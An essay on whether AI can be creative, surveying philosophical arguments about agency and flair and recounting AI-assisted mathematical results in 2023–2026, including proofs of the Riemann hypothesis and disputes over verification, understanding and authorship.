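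Thomson-Jones (2026), in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the old argument that computers cannot be creative because they only follow rules, since artists can be creative while following strict rules. The French writer Georges Perec, for example, wrote a novel without the letter e. But she argues that such work is creative only if an agent makes it. The rules of generative AI model some of the functions of agency, but in her view they cannot produce agency itself.

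Whether she is right depends on what agency is. A computer model of a storm produces no rain, but a computer model of a pocket calculator does add. If agency consists in pursuing goals and responding to reasons, as List thinks, it is like adding, and a good enough model of an agent would be an agent. If agency requires experience, it may be more like rain, and even a good model might not have it. We can't tell which account is right just from the fact that a program runs on rules.

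In *Can AI Create with flair?*, Alice Helliwell (2026) takes the opposite side. Gaut uses "flair" for what separates creative work from luck and routine, and Helliwell finds four requirements in his account. The maker must have a purpose, show skill or understanding, use judgment in applying any rules, and be able to evaluate the work. The evaluation requirement is meant to exclude chimpanzees that keep adding paint until a trainer takes the picture away.

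Helliwell argues that AI can meet all four. A trained image generator may start from random noise, but what it has learned shapes the result, so the picture is not pure luck. Its designers did not write out the rules it learned. Gaut accepted John Searle's argument that computers understand nothing, and so denied that they could be creative. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Helliwell doubts the argument, and adds that skill could take the place of understanding anyway. Great athletes do not always make good coaches, which suggests that people can do something superbly without being able to explain it. She concludes that AI can have flair without being an agent in the full sense.

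Her argument is weakest on evaluation. Her example is a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another scores them by how well they would pass for images in the training set. This is a kind of evaluation, but it rewards resemblance, so a strikingly original picture could get a low score. And when a person makes fifty pictures with an image generator and keeps the best, the person is doing the job of the chimpanzee's trainer. However, the objection applies only to particular systems, since AlphaGo evaluated its own positions well enough to beat Lee Sedol.

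Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, explain why the clumsy visitor who spilled the paint was not creative, and their explanation does not require agency. They define creativity as an ability to produce new, valuable and surprising things. The visitor lacks it, because knocking over more paint would almost certainly make a mess. An artist's intentions are good evidence of the ability, but other evidence, such as a long record of good work, can replace them. Pearson and colleagues also found that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books since about 2017, though they admit that some of those uses may come from people who deny that AI is creative. Their account lets researchers test whether a machine is creative by giving it new tasks, which would be impossible if creativity depended on the machine's inner life.

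Some kinds of agency improve results. Chai and Railton point out that systems that act can learn from the results of their actions, and that DeepMind's game programs improved as the company removed human input, until AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself. But this kind of agency consists of their seven capacities, which programs can all have to some degree. Neither Brainard nor Thomson-Jones shows that a poem or a theorem would have to be worse because its maker did not care about it.

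Brainard names one thing she thinks uncurious machines cannot give us even in principle. She quotes the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, who said that stories are in the end about one person telling another how something feels and asking whether it feels the same to them. Suppose a program wrote a letter of condolence that matched a friend's word for word. The program's letter might still comfort the reader, but the reader could not learn from it that a friend was grieving too. If machines feel nothing, they cannot offer this, however well they write.

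## 2023 to 2026: AI and open problems in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of whether a machine can produce something new, because nobody had the answers to give it and a proof is right or wrong regardless of who wrote it.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

The first successes came on problems where a computer can score a proposed answer. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a language model with an automatic scorer. It works in a loop:

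1. People write most of a program and leave one function for the language model to fill in.
2. The model sees a few of the best versions of that function so far and writes a new one.
3. The scorer runs the program, discards the new version if it fails, and otherwise records how good the result is.
4. The best versions become the examples for later rounds.

FunSearch's best-known result is about cap sets. There are 3^8 = 6,561 points with eight coordinates, each of them 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of these points that contains no line, and mathematicians want to find the largest one.

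With eight coordinates, the points that use only 0s and 1s form a cap set of 2^8 = 256 points, because three values cannot all differ when there are only two to choose from. The largest cap set with four coordinates has 20 points, and joining these points end to end in every possible pairing gives a cap set of 20 × 20 = 400 eight-coordinate points. The largest previously known had 496 points, and FunSearch wrote a program that builds one with 512.

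DeepMind's researchers had written the part of the program that takes the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. The language model wrote the function that sets the priorities. Most of its attempts were useless and the scorer rejected them, much as in the search Turing had described for his learning machine.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to whole programs. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices (square tables of numbers) takes 64 multiplications by the school method and 49 by a method Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it in 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

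In both cases people chose the problem and wrote the scorer, and the machine supplied a construction that none of them knew. But the method has a narrow range, because a scorer can confirm that a cap set has 512 points, while examples can't show that 513 is impossible. Most famous conjectures are about every number or every network, so settling them usually takes a proof.

### Checking a proof by computer

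Lean, a proof assistant that appeared in 2013, can check proofs much as the scorer checks cap sets. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), it spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking they used to do by hand. Somebody writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's language. A small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms by the permitted rules.

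Lean's kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people care about. If somebody defined "even number" so that no number was even, Goldbach's conjecture would follow in one line. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard therefore listed four questions to ask about any proof that an AI writes in Lean. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the formal statement? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

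### Erdős, Navier–Stokes and the October release

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years, as the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. Erdős had posed the question and guessed the answer incorrectly.

In September OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to the proof, a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can break down under these equations, with some quantity growing without limit in a finite time. Whether this can happen was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes of $1 million each in 2000. De Toffoli and Duede write that the announcement set off a heated dispute about how much human mathematicians and the AI had each contributed.

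OpenAI published a written argument and a Lean proof. Torres reports that in October the researchers Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the two do not correspond. A Lean proof establishes the theorem it states, but it does not show that a different written argument is correct, so anyone who wants to learn from the written version still has to check it by hand.

On 6 October OpenAI released many more results at once. The number theorist Frank Calegari puts the number of papers at over 700. Torres cites a count of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt each, so people usually supplied little more than a question. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) called the release a watershed. He found "some tremendous ideas" in papers that were atrociously written and sometimes wrong.

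The October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, each point of a network gets one of a fixed number of colours, and each link has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. It is easy to check whether a colouring can satisfy every link by picking a colour for one point, following the links, and trying the next colour if that fails. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard once a few links may fail, and that with enough colours, even telling a network where 99% of the links can be satisfied from one where only 1% can is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as thousands of well-known problems that have no known fast method.

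Suppose somebody wants to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that improving that guarantee is NP-hard, so if it is true, there is little point in looking for a better fast method.

OpenAI's proof came with a formal version in Lean. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Proofs of this type usually depend on a construction, a way of converting any case of a known hard problem into a case of the new one, and finding it is most of the work. Moshkovitz knew what people had already tried, and she had no reason to exaggerate the originality of a proof that a program had found before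 she did. She is one expert, but her judgment is better evidence of originality than a test score or an audience vote.

### A fast algorithm for 3-SAT

The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every choice takes 2^n steps, which is about 10^30 for 100 variables. Better methods had reduced the number of steps, but the exponent always grew in proportion to n. Around 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that no method could avoid this, a claim known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A method that took 2^(n/log n) steps would have refuted it, because n/log n grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, but one that took 2^(n/100) steps would not.

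On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI refutation of the hypothesis with a proof in Lean. Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. So people quickly understood the result and improved on the AI's presentation of it.

Anthropic also published a refutation, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The paper reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. People had stated the problem decades earlier and had built and trained the model, but by this account nobody suggested a method or steered the search. The model also could not simply have taken the answer from the literature, since many published results assumed that no such algorithm exists.

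### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result of the year was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below any number x. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula overestimates this by 38,263. The hypothesis is equivalent to saying that this error does not grow much faster than the square root of x, which is a million when x is a trillion.

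Earlier in the autumn, an AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts have since unpacked that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), and one mathematician called its implications "staggering". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he found with Claude.

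Few people had expected the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that a forecasting site had put the proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and in 2035 just before the announcement. When asked for the odds of a proof within about 40 days, Claude had answered 0.05% and said that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. This was the same sort of mistake that Allen Brady had made about the fifth Busy Beaver number.

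Alpöge chose the problem and had been preparing for it since he was a student. According to his announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, he decided to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified "toy" problem, and he found the situation in number theory that matched it. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

He gives one example of what Claude contributed. The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in the 1960s on a related problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To count certain points, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero several times at each of them. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, so if the degree is 1,000 and each point counts as ten zeros, there are at most 100 points. This repetition, called multiplicity, makes the bound small, but whole numbers have no obvious counterpart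 to it.

Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which would replace one repetition. Claude suggested using √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Part of the background came from an AI system at OpenAI, a rival company. Alpöge's timeline begins with OpenAI's announcement on 6 October and ends on 16 November.

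Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines long. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after working through Buzzard's four questions. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it, so Alpöge could not have altered it to fit his proof. Two independent tools confirmed that he had proved exactly that statement. Several checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been proved never to accept a false one.

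Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes his check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend and found no errors. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reached the same result at MIT. Both men ran their checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool, but the checkers themselves are ordinary programs that anybody can run without Claude, and dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same output.

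So the theorem is as secure as any in mathematics, but it is harder to say how new the ideas are. Alpöge calls some of them new and shocking, though he is not a neutral judge. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thought the argument drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. That leaves open whether the proof contains a new construction, of the sort Moshkovitz found in the Unique Games proof, or an extraordinary combination of existing ones. Even if it is a combination, number theorists had missed it despite having the same tools.

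### How much Alpöge's guidance mattered

The 3-SAT algorithm and the Riemann proof came from the same company's models about a month apart, but people contributed to them in very different ways. Alpöge worked with Claude for months on number theory and set the direction for the Riemann proof, so he has a claim to part of the credit. Nobody has a similar claim to the 3-SAT algorithm, because nobody gave Claude the idea for its core.

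It is difficult to say how large a part Alpöge played, because nobody knows what Claude would have done with the Riemann hypothesis without him. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), calls Alpöge perhaps the most adept individual at getting new theorems out of AI, but does not know how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power. It would help to give the same model the same problem without Alpöge's ideas and see how far it got. Lenat faced a similar difficulty when he credited himself with 60% of a victory at Traveller, but he judged his program's results every morning, whereas Alpöge says he could not fully follow what Claude did towards the end.

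A person may have had the leading idea for the Riemann proof, but that was not the case for the 3-SAT algorithm. The algorithm is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a machine can finish a proof but a person must always have the leading idea.

### The proof written without AI

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted another proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 940-page draft by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo that he described as "all human, with no AI" (Vakil, 2026, *Hurried Announcement*). Brian Conrad of Stanford had been studying the draft for months and had sent extensive comments, and Vakil wrote that it was looking good so far. They had planned to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish it before announcing anything. If the proof had held up, people and machines would have solved the problem at almost the same time.

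The draft has not held up. About eight hours later, Torres recounts, Vakil added a note that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. Such reports need care, because AI models often make easily fixed errors sound serious. But about ninety people then formalised the draft in Lean with the help of coding agents. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that they found 293 statements false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Proving that step would be as hard as proving the hypothesis, and at the end of November the draft was not a proof.

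This doesn't show that people could not have proved it. Masullo may still repair the draft, and others may find their own proofs now that they know the hypothesis is true.

### Lovelace's remark about anticipating truths

Lovelace wrote in Note G that the Analytical Engine had no power of anticipating analytical relations or truths. The Riemann hypothesis is an analytical truth in her sense, and a machine has now helped to establish it before any person could do so alone. Her remark was correct about the engine but is false as a claim about all machines.

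One can defend it by taking "anticipate" more strictly, to mean sensing that something is true before there is a proof. In that sense Riemann anticipated his hypothesis in 1859 and Claude only caught up with him. The defence works less well for the other results, where machines reached truths that leading experts had guessed wrongly. Erdős had expected the opposite of what the OpenAI model proved, and many computer scientists had based work on the assumption that no fast algorithm for 3-SAT existed. Claude's √X was also a guess that came before the proof, and like AlphaGo's move 37, it turned out to be valuable only many steps later.

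In 1950, Turing answered the objection that such theorems are already implicit in the axioms. Gödel's theorem does not support a limit in principle here, because all of these results follow from the usual axioms.

People posed every problem described here. A critic could say that the real creative act is asking a question that occupies mathematicians for 150 years, and that no machine has yet done that. Computers have not existed for 150 years, so none could have met that standard yet. Machines can propose conjectures: Lenat's program AM proposed a version of Goldbach's conjecture in the 1970s, though it was poor at telling its good ideas from its bad ones.

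### Mathematicians who think the wrong thing is being measured

Many mathematicians accept all of these results but are unhappy about them. On 11 September 2026, before the October release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected that AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, whereas mathematicians care about them mainly because working on them leads to understanding.

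The history of mathematics supports them. A yes or no about the Riemann hypothesis would have added little to what mathematicians already believed, and many had long been proving theorems that began "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". They hoped a proof would explain *why* the primes behave as they do, and that the explanation would work elsewhere. If companies collect the answers without explaining them, they take away young people's reason to spend years on such problems and put nothing in its place. Calegari similarly wrote that solving every problem in one large programme of number theory would not "solve" number theory, any more than the periodic table solved chemistry.

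*Open Letter about the Mathathon* objects to an event at Caltech where participants would use AI on open problems. It says that mathematicians have to check, explain and sometimes discredit what AI companies announce, without pay or acknowledgement, and that someone who has nearly finished proving a theorem loses the credit when a company announces it first. It adds that mathematicians also look after their subject by giving talks, training students and taking care not to snatch a result from a colleague at the last moment.

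The medallists' objection concerns how people come to understand mathematics, not how the machine works. The letter also contains a complaint about credit. Neither document names a result that a machine could not produce, so they could both be entirely right even if AI has no limit in principle.

### Tao on digesting proofs

In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Terence Tao, one of the medallists, argued that mathematicians should put less emphasis on generating proofs and more on "proof digestion". This includes explaining proofs, refereeing them and finding for each result "its right proof rather than its first proof". Journals and prizes reward whoever finds a proof first because proofs used to be scarce, but Tao expected them to become abundant.

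On 20 November he ranked three AI-assisted results that had come out that day by how well anyone understood them. First was a readable proof about fluids without friction, followed by a readable but incomplete one about fluids with friction. The Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, came last.

Tao's point would imply a limit on results if only people could digest a proof, but he does not claim this. He did call AI's record at exposition "decidedly mixed" because AI tends to dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the interesting ones. People have had to do much of the digesting so far. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) found OpenAI's papers hard to understand and short of citations, and invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite them.

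Machines have begun to help with this too. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter version of the Riemann proof. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein confirmed proves the same five theorems, and an edition of about 300,000 lines meant for reading. The difference in length suggests that shortening a proof does not necessarily make it easier to understand.

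Rubinstein also used Claude and AI tools from two other companies to write a 265-page guide to the argument in the classical style. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. A reader can follow the outline of the proof but has to trust Lean for the rest. This version of the guide appeared only two days after the proof, so its gaps are not evidence of a permanent limit on AI.

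### Proofs that nobody understands

De Toffoli and Duede go further than Tao and question whether the Lean code counts as a proof. For most of history, they argue, people could prove a theorem only if they grasped the ideas that make it true. Mathematicians could share a proof and build on its ideas. Readers also had reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they could check the proof themselves.

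Nobody gets that experience from seventeen million lines of code. A mathematician who believes the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted the proof is relying on testimony, even if it is extremely reliable. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying of the new proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

A reader of Calegari's blog replied that nobody understands the whole classification of finite simple groups either, and mathematicians accept that theorem, whose proof fills thousands of pages by many people. The parallel is imperfect because somebody understood each part of that proof when they wrote it, whereas in late November there were parts of the Riemann proof that no person had read. But human referees are worse than Lean at finding mistakes. An expert had studied Masullo's draft for months without finding the gap that the formalisation exposed.

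The objection is strong as a claim about what the Riemann proof had given people by the end of November. As an argument that a machine has not proved the theorem, it depends on defining a proof as something that people understand. If a student worked through the shortened version next year and saw why it works, then by this definition the code would have become a proof, or at least have yielded one, although the machine had done nothing more. De Toffoli and Duede are therefore describing a relation between a text and its readers, which can change. Experts have already understood the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and others simplified the 3-SAT result within days.

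Their objection would establish a limit in principle only if machines had to keep producing proofs that people could never understand and nothing could translate. That might happen for some theorems, but it would then be a limit on human understanding that machines had passed.

### The dispute over authorship

Mathematicians also disagree about whose names belong on the papers. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI. The Leiden Declaration, a set of guidelines from June that thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs its mathematical papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

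These conventions reflect different ideas of what an author is. If an author is whoever had the ideas, leaving Claude off the Riemann proof would credit Alpöge with steps he says were not his. If an author is someone who answers for a paper, corrects its mistakes and credits earlier mathematicians, a person or a company can do this, but it is doubtful that a model can. That responsibility matters when mathematicians object to a paper, as Calegari did when he complained that OpenAI's October papers violated their expectations about attribution. A paper could meet both demands by naming a responsible author and stating separately what the machine did.

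Conrad told *The New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Calegari disagreed, and asked whether Alpöge should have thrown it in the trash. In his view, a proof always used to come with an author's understanding of it, but now a proof can appear without that understanding. He also thought that Alpöge was not claiming credit for the proof in the traditional sense. He compared Alpöge to someone in a library of all possible books who finds one that contains a proof and takes it off the shelf, an image he borrowed from the mathematician Daniel Litt.

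The image makes the achievement sound smaller than it is, because finding the right book is the whole difficulty, as it was for George Eliot when she wrote *Middlemarch*. A reader objected to the wording, and Calegari agreed that it unintentionally suggested a lack of agency. He added, "I don't know how to judge Levent's achievement."

Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT expect such disputes to fade. In an essay that McBurnett describes, they compare mathematicians to people in a city that uses gold as money. If strangers arrived who could make gold from anything, people would soon stop fighting over it. They predict that recognition will go instead to those who explain, teach and judge mathematics well. Even then, anyone extending the Riemann proof would need to know where its ideas came from, and Alpöge's account of which parts were his and which were Claude's is more useful for that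 than any list of authors.
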